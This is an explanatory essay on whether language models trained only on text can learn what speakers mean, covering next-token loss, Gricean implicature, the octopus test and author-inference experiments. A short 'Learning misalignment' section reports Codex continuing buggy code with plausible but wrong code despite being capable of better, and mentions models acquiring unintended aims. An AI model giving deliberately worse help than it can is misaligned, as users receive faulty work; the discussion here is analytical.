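# Does training on text alone teach a language model how people communicate?

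## Predicting text and communicating with it

A large language model, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Llama families, is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers start by training the network to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. People wrote that text for purposes such as selling a bicycle or arguing with a neighbour, and they chose their words for readers they expected to understand more than the words spell out. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn about this kind of communication from the text alone.

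Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, trace the question to the mathematics of grammar learning. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that a learner who sees only grammatical sentences, and never finds out which sentences are ungrammatical, cannot in general be sure of arriving at the right grammar. A probabilistic approach avoids this problem because estimating how likely sentences are is easier than finding the exact rules. Language models take this approach and have learned a great deal about grammar. The dispute has since moved to meaning, particularly what speakers mean on a given occasion.

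### How next-token prediction works

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the network produces a raw score for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called the softmax turns these scores into the model's probabilities for the next token, which are positive and add up to one: 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

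Training compares them with the token that actually comes next in the text. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

The probabilities of the other candidates do not enter the formula. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average loss, and training continues through the text. At each position, the model receives the true preceding words, regardless of what it predicted earlier. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

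If a model gives "hot" a probability of 1/2 after the words "The kettle is", and "hot" comes next, the loss is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2; another base only changes the unit). If the model had given "hot" a probability of 1/8, the loss would have been 3 bits, since each halving of the probability adds one bit. The loss on the word depends only on the probability the model gave it. One writer may have written "The kettle is hot" to keep a child's hand away, and another to offer a guest some tea, but the loss is 1 bit in both cases if the model gave "hot" a probability of 1/2.

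The writer's purpose can still affect the loss indirectly, through its effects on the text. Suppose that a small corpus contains "The kettle is" many times, half of them in warnings and half in offers of tea. The warnings always continue with "hot". The offers continue with "hot" half the time and with "on" the other half. Overall, "hot" follows in three cases out of four. A model given only these three words does best by matching that frequency, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. Putting 99% on "hot" would raise the average to about 1.7 bits, because the loss would be so high whenever "on" followed. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of how developers train models on human feedback, likewise describes pretraining as estimating the probability distribution that generated the training text.

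Suppose that every warning begins "Mind your fingers". A model that uses this clue can give "hot" a probability of 1 in the warnings and 1/2 in the offers, which lowers its average loss to 0.5 bits. So the objective rewards a model for picking up signs of what the writer was doing, provided that those signs are in the text. If they are missing, more training on the same text can't produce this improvement. Even when they are present, the model could achieve the whole improvement by associating "fingers" with "hot", without representing a warning.

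Predicting text can teach a model many other things. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model that learns to complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" has learned that these are flowers, and that completing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic. A model that often sees "The professor said that he" may also learn to associate professors with men. They think contact with the real world can help build more powerful models, but that text alone is already "remarkably useful".

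A model that predicts text can also write it. A program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text and repeats. If the program produces "The kettle is hot", it does so because those tokens were probable at that point in the text. Researchers disagree about whether anything in this process corresponds to a reason for saying that the kettle is hot.

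### Base models and deployed systems

The first and longest phase of training, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may write four more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note that a base model is generally not yet suited to practical use, and that developers then adapt it in a phase called post-training.

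One part of post-training is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with suitable responses. The model is still predicting tokens, with the same loss described above, but in text that someone selected or wrote for the purpose. In preference tuning, people (or another model) mark one of two responses as better, and training makes that one more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known method. For mathematics and programming, van Duijn and colleagues describe another kind of training, in which an automatic checker gives a reward of +1 or −1 depending on whether the model's answer is correct. The checker does not compare the answer with what a human author would have written next.

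Today's leading systems are therefore trained on more than text prediction. Cheng and Cotterell make this point about the most capable models, and add that human preference judgements carry a signal about successful communication that raw text does not contain. Many systems also take in images. A deployed chatbot's ability to understand a hint is evidence about the whole of its training, and only a test on a base model can show what prediction contributed. Even then, Van Duijn and colleagues list as an open question whether a model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, with post-training merely finding a good way to bring it out. According to Jurafsky and Martin, pretraining text also includes question-and-answer lists, translations and documents with their summaries, all of which show language being used for a practical purpose.

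### What communication involves

Ana comes into Ben's kitchen and asks, "Is there any tea?" Ben answers, "The kettle is hot."

The form of his answer is the part that can be observed, such as the sounds, the letters in a transcript or the tokens a model receives. Its conventional meaning is what the sentence means in all contexts, roughly that a certain kettle is at a high temperature. His communicative intent is what he is trying to achieve by saying it on this occasion, which is to let Ana know that she can have tea. If he had said the same sentence to a toddler reaching for the handle, the form and conventional meaning would have been the same, but his intent would have been to warn the child. Bender and Koller (2020) make these distinctions in *Climbing towards NLU*, though they use "meaning" alone for the relation between a form and the intents it can be used to convey.

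A communicative intent is an unusual kind of intention because, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, the speaker wants the hearer to recognise it. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* explains that the communication succeeds if the hearer does. Ben may also hope that a cup of tea will keep Ana quiet while he reads the paper, but he does not want her to notice that hope, so it is not part of what he communicates, however much it influenced his answer.

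Ben never said that there was tea. To explain how Ana gets there, Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle: each contributes what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point, and expects the others to do likewise. Under this principle he placed four groups of maxims, which the encyclopedia article *Conversational Implicature* sets out:

- Quantity: give as much information as is required, and no more.
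- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Ana can infer what Ben means. She asked about tea, and he replied with a fact about a kettle, which does not by itself answer her question. But she has no reason to think he is ignoring her, so he must consider the kettle's temperature relevant. It is relevant if there is tea and the water is ready for it. Ben knows that she can work this out, and he has done nothing to stop her, so he means that she can have tea. An implicature is something a speaker conveys in this way without stating it.

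An implicature is weaker than an entailment, which must be true if the sentence is true. "The kettle is hot" entails that the kettle is not cold, so Ben cannot add "but it's cold" without contradicting himself. He can add "but I'm out of tea", which would be an odd answer and would cancel the implicature that there is tea, but would not make anything he said false. This matters for a model that learns from text, because the transcript may never state that there is tea.

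The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature lists several problems with Grice's account: its principles predict implicatures that do not arise, they can clash with each other, and speakers often have goals other than cooperation. Neo-Gricean theories revise the maxims, while relevance theory replaces them with a principle of communicative efficiency. These theories disagree about how a hearer gets from the sentence's meaning to the speaker's, but the kettle example relies only on their agreement that the two can differ.

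Ana also uses context, which is everything besides the current utterance that helps her interpret it, such as her own question a moment earlier, the kitchen, the time of day and what she knows about Ben. Their common ground is the part of the context that each assumes the other knows and accepts. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines it as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a group of people believe they share. The term goes back to lectures Grice gave in 1967.

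Common ground requires more than shared information. Suppose Ana, in the hallway, and Ben, in his chair, both hear the kettle click off. Both know that the kettle is hot, but neither knows that the other knows. Once Ben says so and Ana believes him, both can rely on it in what they say next. Ana can ask "Where is it?" and count on Ben to understand that "it" is the kettle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) describes three ways of making this precise. The simplest treats common ground as the set of possibilities that the conversation has left open, so Ben's remark removes every possibility in which the kettle is cold. One objection in the entry is that this set is the same whether two people hold the information in common or each just happen to have it. Another account defines common ground through beliefs about beliefs. On one version, Ana and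 Ben must both believe that the kettle is hot, both believe that they both believe it, and both believe that too. Other versions continue the series without end, which some philosophers find psychologically absurd. The third account treats common ground as a matter of norms rather than states of mind.

Text can leave all of this out. A transcript of the scene would contain only a question about tea and a statement about a kettle. A novelist would probably add the steam and the two cups on the table, and a recipe or manual spells out a good deal because its reader is a stranger. People in the same room, or who know each other well, write down much less. A base model learns from all these kinds of text without access to the surrounding situation.

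### Learning misalignment

Suppose a developer trains a model on a vast number of such transcripts until it predicts them as well as any model could. Its users want it to distinguish warnings from offers. It may learn to do so if good prediction requires the distinction, but training doesn't directly reward it for making that distinction. Learning misalignment can be provisionally defined as a mismatch between what the training objective rewards a model for learning and what its builders or users need it to learn.

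The phrase does not appear to have a settled meaning in the research literature, which has several related terms. The nearest is "objective mismatch" in *RLHF Deciphered*, the gap between the aim of pretraining, which is to capture the statistics of language, and the aim of a user, who wants help with a specific goal. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) uses the same term for a different gap, between a training loss that scores single tokens and evaluations that score whole outputs. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) uses "objective misalignment" for the difference between the predictions a user would ideally want and the system's predictions. It separates this from "expressivity misalignment", a structural limit on how much of what the user wants a prompt can convey to the system.

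A model can be misaligned without having bad goals, or any goals. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an early example from Codex, a programming model trained by next-token prediction. When a user's code contained subtle mistakes, Codex could continue it with code that looked good but was wrong, even when it was capable of better. This is a reasonable prediction, since code with mistakes tends to have more of them further down, but it is useless as help. The paper calls the model "misaligned", which it informally defines as being capable of a task but "choosing" not to do it, with the verb in quotation marks. It also reports that the trend with model size suggested the problem would persist, and might grow, with more data, parameters and training. We would expect this if the training objective were at fault, because a better predictor is also better at predicting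 mistakes.

The word "misalignment" more often brings to mind a system that pursues its own ends. Some writers explicitly separate the two senses. *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, applies the word only to what models do, leaving aside whether they have hidden motives. Conversely, even if an objective rewarded exactly what users need, the model could still acquire some other aim that happened to earn the same reward during training.

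### Three views and where they part

Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. On their view, the transcript of Ana and Ben contains their words but not their purposes, so a model trained on such transcripts learns only how the words are arranged.

Others reply that people's purposes shape text so thoroughly that a sufficiently good predictor has to infer them. "Mind your fingers" makes "hot" easier to predict because someone was giving a warning. Across billions of documents, the best way to predict what people write may be to work out who is writing, what they believe and what they want.

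The remaining view is that by predicting text, a model learns the form of language very well, including its grammar and much of its vocabulary, but learns less well how to use language, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of situations and an understanding of other people.

These views lead to different expectations that researchers can test. One concerns how much of a speaker's intent any learner could recover from the words alone; the second view is correct only if a good deal of it is recoverable. Another is whether trained models do recover it and then act on it, since a model might classify Ben's answer correctly in a quiz and still respond to a similar hint as if it were a remark about temperature. A third is whether models learn to reason or learn what written reasoning looks like. The last concerns the cause of models' errors. If a model's unreliable behaviour comes from learning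 on text alone, then feedback, interaction and images should reduce it. If the errors persist despite all three, their cause must lie at least partly elsewhere.

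## The view that text alone cannot teach what speakers mean

When Bender and Koller published their argument in 2020, researchers and journalists were already saying that models such as BERT and GPT-2 understood language. The argument is about what these models train on, so making a model larger does not by itself address it. It applies to any system trained only to predict strings, which today means a base model. Bender and Koller exclude systems also trained on data such as reading comprehension questions, because the annotations contain information beyond form.

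### The argument

Bender and Koller write their definition of meaning as a relation between E, the set of expressions in a language, and I, the set of communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

M is a collection of pairs (e, i), so "The kettle is hot" appears in one pair with the offer of tea and in another with the warning. Intents are about something outside language, which may be the room the speakers are standing in, a bank account, or a world that exists only in the speaker's mind.

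On this view, understanding an expression means retrieving the intent i from the expression e. Because one expression can go with many intents, the listener needs an intermediate step, so Bender and Koller add a relation C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their conventional meanings. Ana learns only the kettle's temperature from the conventional meaning, and she needs context to work out the speaker's intent. Conventional meaning also connects language to something outside it, because it needs an interpretation, such as a way of checking whether the sentence is true in a given situation.

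The last premise is that a language model's training data contain only members of E, so they include only one half of each pair. Bender and Koller conclude that a model cannot learn M, or even C, from that half alone.

The argument depends on the claim that text alone cannot teach a model C, the conventional meaning of sentences. Someone who overhears "The kettle is hot" through a wall understands the sentence in the ordinary sense, without knowing whether the speaker meant it as an offer or a warning. If a model could learn C from text, it would be in roughly the same position, and most people would say that it understood something.

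The following case, which Bender and Koller do not discuss, shows why a model might be unable to learn C from text alone. Suppose a model reads a lot of text about kettles and works out from the surrounding words that "The kettle is hot" occurs in two kinds of passage, which we would recognise as warnings and offers of tea. Now imagine another world where people write the same strings in the same proportions, but use our warnings to offer tea and our offers of tea to warn. Their corpus is identical to ours, so a model trained on it ends up in the same state. More text would add words such as "burn", "hospital" and "biscuit", but people in the other world could use those words differently too. The model can learn how all these expressions relate to each other without anything connecting them to the world.

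Bender and Koller place their argument beside two older ones. In John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters. People outside believe the room understands Chinese, but Searle holds that nothing in it does. Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990, is how symbols get connected to what they stand for. Nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because each definition leads only to more Chinese. Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. Bender and Koller doubt that a system trained only on form could keep giving good answers, and they use a story about an octopus to explain why.

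### The octopus test

A and B, two English speakers, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and can often replace each other. Eventually O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

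At first A only wants to chat about her day. Bender and Koller think O could manage this, because small talk is mainly social and a reply only has to be coherent with what came before. They concede that prediction alone can produce passable conversation.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks for his experiences and suggestions. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it has noticed that these words are used like "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply. A may well accept it, and Bender and Koller say that this is because she supplies all the meaning herself. People who send English sentences usually mean something by them, so she takes the message as encouragement from B, although O meant nothing by it.

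This is a fair warning against judging a chatbot by how sensible it seems. But A would have interpreted the message the same way if B had sent it, since listeners always contribute a good deal to what they understand. Her contribution shows that a convincing reply can come from something without intents, but not that a particular reply did. The reader knows that O means nothing by the message because the story stipulates what O has and hasn't learned.

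Finally a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she means and cannot help. It would now fail the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation, but the bear eats A before she notices. Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the plea for help. In one continuation, the advice was to punch the bear and then run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over one's head, which would supposedly stop the heart and remove all fear.

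The bear example tests several abilities at once. Many people who know what bears and sticks are would have no useful advice, while an octopus that had intercepted a survival manual could copy a good answer from it. Bender and Koller acknowledge that the task also takes reasoning and creative thinking, so they add two cases that isolate the problem of meaning.

### Java without execution, photographs without captions

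The first case uses the programming language Java, because what a program does depends very little on who wrote it or why. A program's meaning is a function from inputs to outputs. In this case, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but is given no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. It is then asked to run a program. Bender and Koller say that it cannot, because the code does not include information on how to execute it.

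Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which check that a function returns the right result. A line such as `assert add(3, 5) == 8;` contains an input and an output. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such lines, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests.

That condition looks too strong for next-token prediction. A model lowers its loss on the "8" if it works out what `add` returns, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is. It might also predict the "8" by a shortcut, so the line doesn't show what a given model learns, but training does favor working out the result. Java is a weak analogy for English because a program's outputs are often strings, so ordinary code can contain both a program and its output. A novelist can write that Ben meant to offer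 Ana some tea, but a model trained on text has to interpret that English sentence too.

In the second case, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Bender and Koller admit that both tests are unfair. Their point is that the tests are unfair because the training data never link the words to the things.

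A learner may not need such links. Bender and Koller mention systems that learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, without any translated sentences. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Such translation is possible because the relations among words in one language resemble those in another, so a program can match the two patterns.

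The same could happen between words and pictures. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite a finding that a model trained on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colour, roughly which colours are close to which. In another study they cite, a few examples of words connected to the world were enough for language models to align their structure with the real one. Bender and Koller allow the learner no such examples, but it might not need any if the pattern were irregular enough, because an uneven arrangement fits in only one way. If colours were instead spaced evenly around a circle, rotating the circle would leave every relation between them unchanged, so the pattern alone would not show which one was red.

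This is a good objection to the photograph case as Bender and Koller describe it, because their learner has the photographs and lacks only the captions. It does not apply to a model that has only text, because that model has no second pattern to match with the one in the text.

### How much can the strings carry?

A text-only model's training data do contain only expressions, but those expressions may still carry enough information about intents, since effects often reveal a good deal about their causes. Bender and Koller themselves describe the messages in the cable as a projection of A's and B's intents, and say that whatever O learns reflects those intents. They add that O cannot form and test hypotheses about the intents, so reconstructing them from form alone is "hopeless".

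Piantadosi and Hill also call text a projection, in their case of how people use concepts, but they draw a more hopeful conclusion. They cite a 1980 result in which physicists reconstructed the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of one dimension over time. They also point out that people can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced that movement. Neither comparison shows that meaning can be recovered from text in the same way, and Piantadosi and Hill claim only that it is plausible to infer some properties of meaning from text. Cheng and Cotterell take up the limits on what text can reveal, which are partly a mathematical question.

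Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text would be enough for O. If the missing half of each pair never appears in the data, more data of the same kind will not supply it. The imaginary world with the same corpus as ours supports the same conclusion. Bender and Koller also give a weaker argument, that people constantly form new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner that generalises doesn't need to memorise every case. Someone who has learned to add can handle sums they have never seen, and O already generalises when it treats coconuts like mangoes.

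Another counterargument is that a neural network's internal representations might themselves be meanings. Bender and Koller grant that these representations capture which words are similar in meaning, but call this a weak reflection of actual meaning. They say the representations are not conventional meanings, because they lack interpretations, and are not intents, because they are not enough to build a coconut catapult with. The catapult is a poor test, since many fluent English speakers could not build one either. Whether a representation needs an interpretation in terms of something outside the network depends on what meaning is, and Piantadosi and Hill fundamentally disagree with Bender and Koller about that.

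### Meaning as a role among concepts

In the two-worlds example, a model could learn only how expressions relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill think such relations make up a large part of meaning. They defend conceptual role theory, which holds that the meaning of a concept lies mainly in its relations to other concepts.

One of their examples is the postage stamp. Everyone can picture a typical one, but a stamp could also be made of clear glass, exist only online or be larger than a house. People know the term without having considered all of these possibilities, so the things it refers to can't determine the concept. Roughly, people know that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The meaning therefore depends on payment, letters and delivery, and when credit cards came along, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.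 Other terms are meaningful but have nothing to refer to, such as "perpetual motion machine", since no such machine can exist.

On this account, a model that assigns high probability to stamps being "affixed" to letters so that the letters can be "delivered" has acquired part of the concept of a stamp. O's concepts lack other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Piantadosi and Hill compare O to people who lived before anyone knew that water is H₂O, who still meant something by "water" even though chemistry later enriched that meaning. Meaning, on this view, comes in degrees, and reference is one optional part of it.

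They accuse Bender and Koller of assuming, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. Their examples do count against anyone who equates meaning with reference, but Bender and Koller define meaning more broadly, in terms of speakers' intents, which can concern imaginary things such as a perpetual motion machine. Bender and Koller also anticipated something like the conceptual-role reply. They accept that a model might learn from form a kind of "deep syntax", a structure of relations among the parts of sentences, but refuse to call it meaning because that would ignore what people use language for.

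The two papers also disagree about what counts as evidence. Bender and Koller use a model's training data to infer what it cannot know. Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to each other, which cannot be determined from its training data or the network's design, so researchers have to examine the states themselves. This is reasonable, but finding the right relations would persuade only people who already accept that relations are enough for meaning.

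Their reply is also much stronger for conventional meaning than for communicative intent. Knowing how kettles, heat and tea relate helps with understanding Ben's sentence, but recognising it as an offer requires knowing what Ana asked and what Ben wants. Piantadosi and Hill say that in 2022 even models trained on images still lacked, among other things, knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words. They think large language models probably plan implicitly as they write, which would give the models' own sentences a purpose of sorts. But this is a conjecture about the intents behind a model's output, whereas the octopus had trouble working out what A intended.

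### Whether a model's words refer

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether the word "coconut" in a model's output could refer to coconuts, regardless of what the model knows about them. They rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

In Mandelkern and Linzen's main example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which states that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though Gödel is the person who fits Luke's only real belief about "Peano". So that belief can't be what makes the name refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the name refers to him because of its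 history. Luke got it from a writer who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the pattern would not be about anyone, because there would be no such chain.

A model trained on the sentence that Luke read takes in a string with the same history of use. The claim that form cannot determine reference leaves out this history. The model doesn't need access to it, any more than Luke does.

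Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense, and perhaps on whether it can intend to use words as others in the community do. The kind of intention they have in mind is simple enough that a small child could have it without being able to explain it, but they do not settle whether a language model could have it.

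Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that intentions cannot be ignored, because history alone does not fix what a word refers to. H₂O has been present throughout the history of the word "water", but so has oxygen, because every molecule of water contains it. The history therefore can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Saul Kripke, whose lectures shaped much of externalism, added the condition that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who thinks models' words refer could try to show that models have such intentions, or could deny that reference requires them. As Ostertag describes it, *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Cappelen and Dever, instead attempts a version of the causal history that does not depend on features peculiar to humans.

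In *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), Baggio and Murphy object to the scope of the argument. *Computational Linguistics* published this reply in June 2026. In the 2024 version, they accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, mainly names such as "Peano" and terms for natural kinds such as "water". The history of "democracy" leads back to a concept, not an object anyone could point at. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and a language model has no location of the right kind. "Us" depends on whom the speaker has in mind.

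Baggio and Murphy go further and say that words never refer, because only people do. This is hard to reconcile with the narrow class they have just allowed, and they see a problem with denying reference outright. For example, a model might write "Peano taught in Bologna", which is false. If "Peano" refers to nobody there, the sentence is false only under a reader's interpretation, which makes it hard to check whether what models write is true. They suggest that the characters a model simulates might count as members of a linguistic community even though the model does not.

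The outcome of this dispute does not affect most of the octopus argument. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that they ask only whether a model's words refer to things in the world, while Bender and Koller ask whether the model can learn how words relate to the world. O's "coconut" might refer to coconuts, thanks to A and B, but O still could not help with a catapult. A word's history also doesn't show what someone is using it for today. It links "kettle" to kettles in general, but Ben is talking about the one in his kitchen. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* similarly separates two parts of Harnad's problem, having knowledge that comes only from text and being unable to tell which cat someone means by "The cat is sleeping" on a given day.

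### Failing in conversation and lacking meaning

In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. "Understand" covers two things here that Bender and Koller do not separate. They predict that a text-trained system will eventually say something that reveals its lack of understanding, as O does when the bear arrives. They also hold that such a system lacks meaning even when it responds well, as O does when it praises the catapult.

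The prediction has done badly in the cases where Bender and Koller made it specific. They had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", not just GPT-2. By 2022 Piantadosi and Hill could cite language models that solved complex quantitative problems and wrote coherent stories, though they do not say how much each result depended on training beyond text prediction. Today's chatbots easily add three and five and give sensible advice about bears, but they have also been through post-training, so their success is weaker evidence about text alone than it appears.

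The general prediction still stands, mostly because it is so hard to refute. Bender and Koller say that a text-only system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but a system that passes one test could still fail a more sensitive one. The prediction becomes meaningful when someone names a task and tries it on a base model.

Under Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, producing the right words is never enough, so no conversation could refute the claim that the system lacks meaning. When considering the possibility of accurate translation without parallel texts, they could therefore suggest that translation may not require understanding. The position is consistent, but a user can learn little from it about whether a model will recognise a warning.

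Whether a later system counts against this claim depends more on how it was trained than on how well it performs. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn meaning from images or from interaction, which they think children also need, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Their argument concerns models trained on text alone, so a chatbot trained on captioned photographs or on people's judgements of its replies is not a counterexample. Neither is a coding model that gets a reward when its program runs correctly, since running the program provides information about what the code does, which the Java case leaves out.

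Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, doubt that adding images or a robot body gives a language model the ability to refer to things in the world. A model that takes in pixels may represent only patterns of pixels, and a language model that sends commands to a robot does not gain this ability just because another part of the system moves. On their account, reference depends on whether training has selected internal states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. They think training on text prediction may select such states in certain domains. If so, some base models would already have what Bender and Koller say they cannot get.

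## The view that predicting text requires inferring its authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from the same fact as Bender and Koller, that the training text contains what people wrote but no direct record of what they had in mind. He draws a more hopeful conclusion: because a writer's state of mind affects what they write, a model can predict the text better by inferring that state of mind.

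### From beliefs to utterances

Andreas describes writers with the belief-desire-intention model, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has a belief B about how the world is and desires D about how it should be. Together these lead to an intention I, which may be a communicative one. Ben believes that the water has boiled and wants Ana to have some tea, so he forms the intention to let her know that she can, and says "The kettle is hot." A corpus then comes about in three steps:

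(B, D) ~ p_agent

I ~ p_intention(· | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from". A writer has some beliefs and desires, forms an intention that fits them, and produces an utterance U that fits the intention. The language model is trained only on the utterances, so it learns to approximate p(U), which is how common each text is across all writers and intentions.

The writers of the web contradict each other about almost everything, but a single document usually has one writer, whose beliefs are mostly consistent. Andreas imagines a text that begins by claiming to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, so a model that relied on majority opinion would predict the rest of the text badly. It would do better by inferring what else such a writer would believe.

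Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, give a general mathematical version of this point. If the training data come from several sources and each document sticks to one of them, a model with the lowest possible loss must use the earlier tokens to narrow down the source, whatever the network's design. When they trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on data from simple artificial sources, the loss at each position approached the value they had calculated. Their result concerns an ideally trained model reading text like its training data, so it shows what training rewards but not how close a real model comes to that ideal.

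Andreas claims that real language models, while predicting text, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it. Andreas also claims that these representations causally affect what the model writes, as a person's intentions affect what they say. Researchers can test the first claim with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations. They can test the second by changing the representation and seeing whether the text changes too.

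### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas first tried both on a toy world with three types of author. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Equal numbers of each type write an encyclopedia. Each article has one author and is a string of ten propositions which that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles, without labeling them by author type, and used them to train a small LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running summary of the text from token to token.

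Information about the author improves a predictor's guesses. Suppose that the two sets are equally large and do not overlap (Andreas says only that they differ). An O-type has twice as many propositions to choose from as an A-type, so it is half as likely to pick any given A proposition. After one A proposition, the odds are 2 to 1 that the author is an A-type rather than an O-type, and the chance that a B proposition comes next is 1 in 6. After five in a row, the odds are 32 to 1 and the chance is 1 in 66. A predictor that ignored the earlier propositions would still put that chance at 1 in 2. Throughout an A-type article, its loss would be one bit higher per proposition than that of a predictor that knew the author.

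Andreas's network learned the pattern. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type and the remaining 36% only with an O-type, which is close to the even split in the encyclopedia. A probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy in articles the probe had not seen. If each token is one proposition and the sets are as supposed above, the highest possible accuracy is 97.9%, because one O-type article in 16 opens with five propositions from the same set, and a reader would reasonably take its author for an A-type or a B-type.

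For the second claim, Andreas started the network from the average internal state it had reached on A-type articles. The network then generated A-type propositions 89% of the time and O-type propositions otherwise.

The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn about authors without labels. It is weaker evidence that a network can infer intentions, because the simulated authors have none. They state their beliefs without addressing anyone, and an author's "type" amounts to which propositions appear together. Someone who thinks that models learn only which expressions occur together can therefore accept all of Andreas's results. He concedes that real people write to achieve goals, and that their beliefs are too complicated to list.

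Labelling training text with its source can make a model worse at inferring the source when the label is missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated sentences from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. Probes could recover those choices from transformers trained without labels, and did so more accurately the more of a sentence the transformer had read. Other transformers trained on a mixture in which half the sentences began with labels naming some or all of the choices. Given the first five tokens of an unlabelled sentence, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 7% for a model trained with three labels and 0% for one trained with all five. Given 25 tokens, the models trained with labels did as well as the one trained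 without them. A model that can read the source from a label gains less during training from learning to infer it. Andreas had suggested that annotating some documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might improve language models. This result is a reason for caution if the model will later be used without such annotations.

### Reviews, beakers and Professor Smith

Andreas cited earlier studies to show that natural text can have the same effect. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte (roughly one character) at a time, without star ratings. They found that the value of one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A cut-off on this unit separated positive from negative IMDB film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, and using all the units raised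 that only to 92.9%. When they held the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote reviews to match, though some of the negative ones still included a line like "Great little item."

Andreas counts this as one aspect of communicative intent, since a reviewer intends to express an attitude. It is about the easiest aspect to find, because reviewers state their attitude openly and repeatedly. Radford and colleagues also describe the unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment, which rises and falls within a review, whereas a unit representing the reviewer's overall verdict would be more stable.

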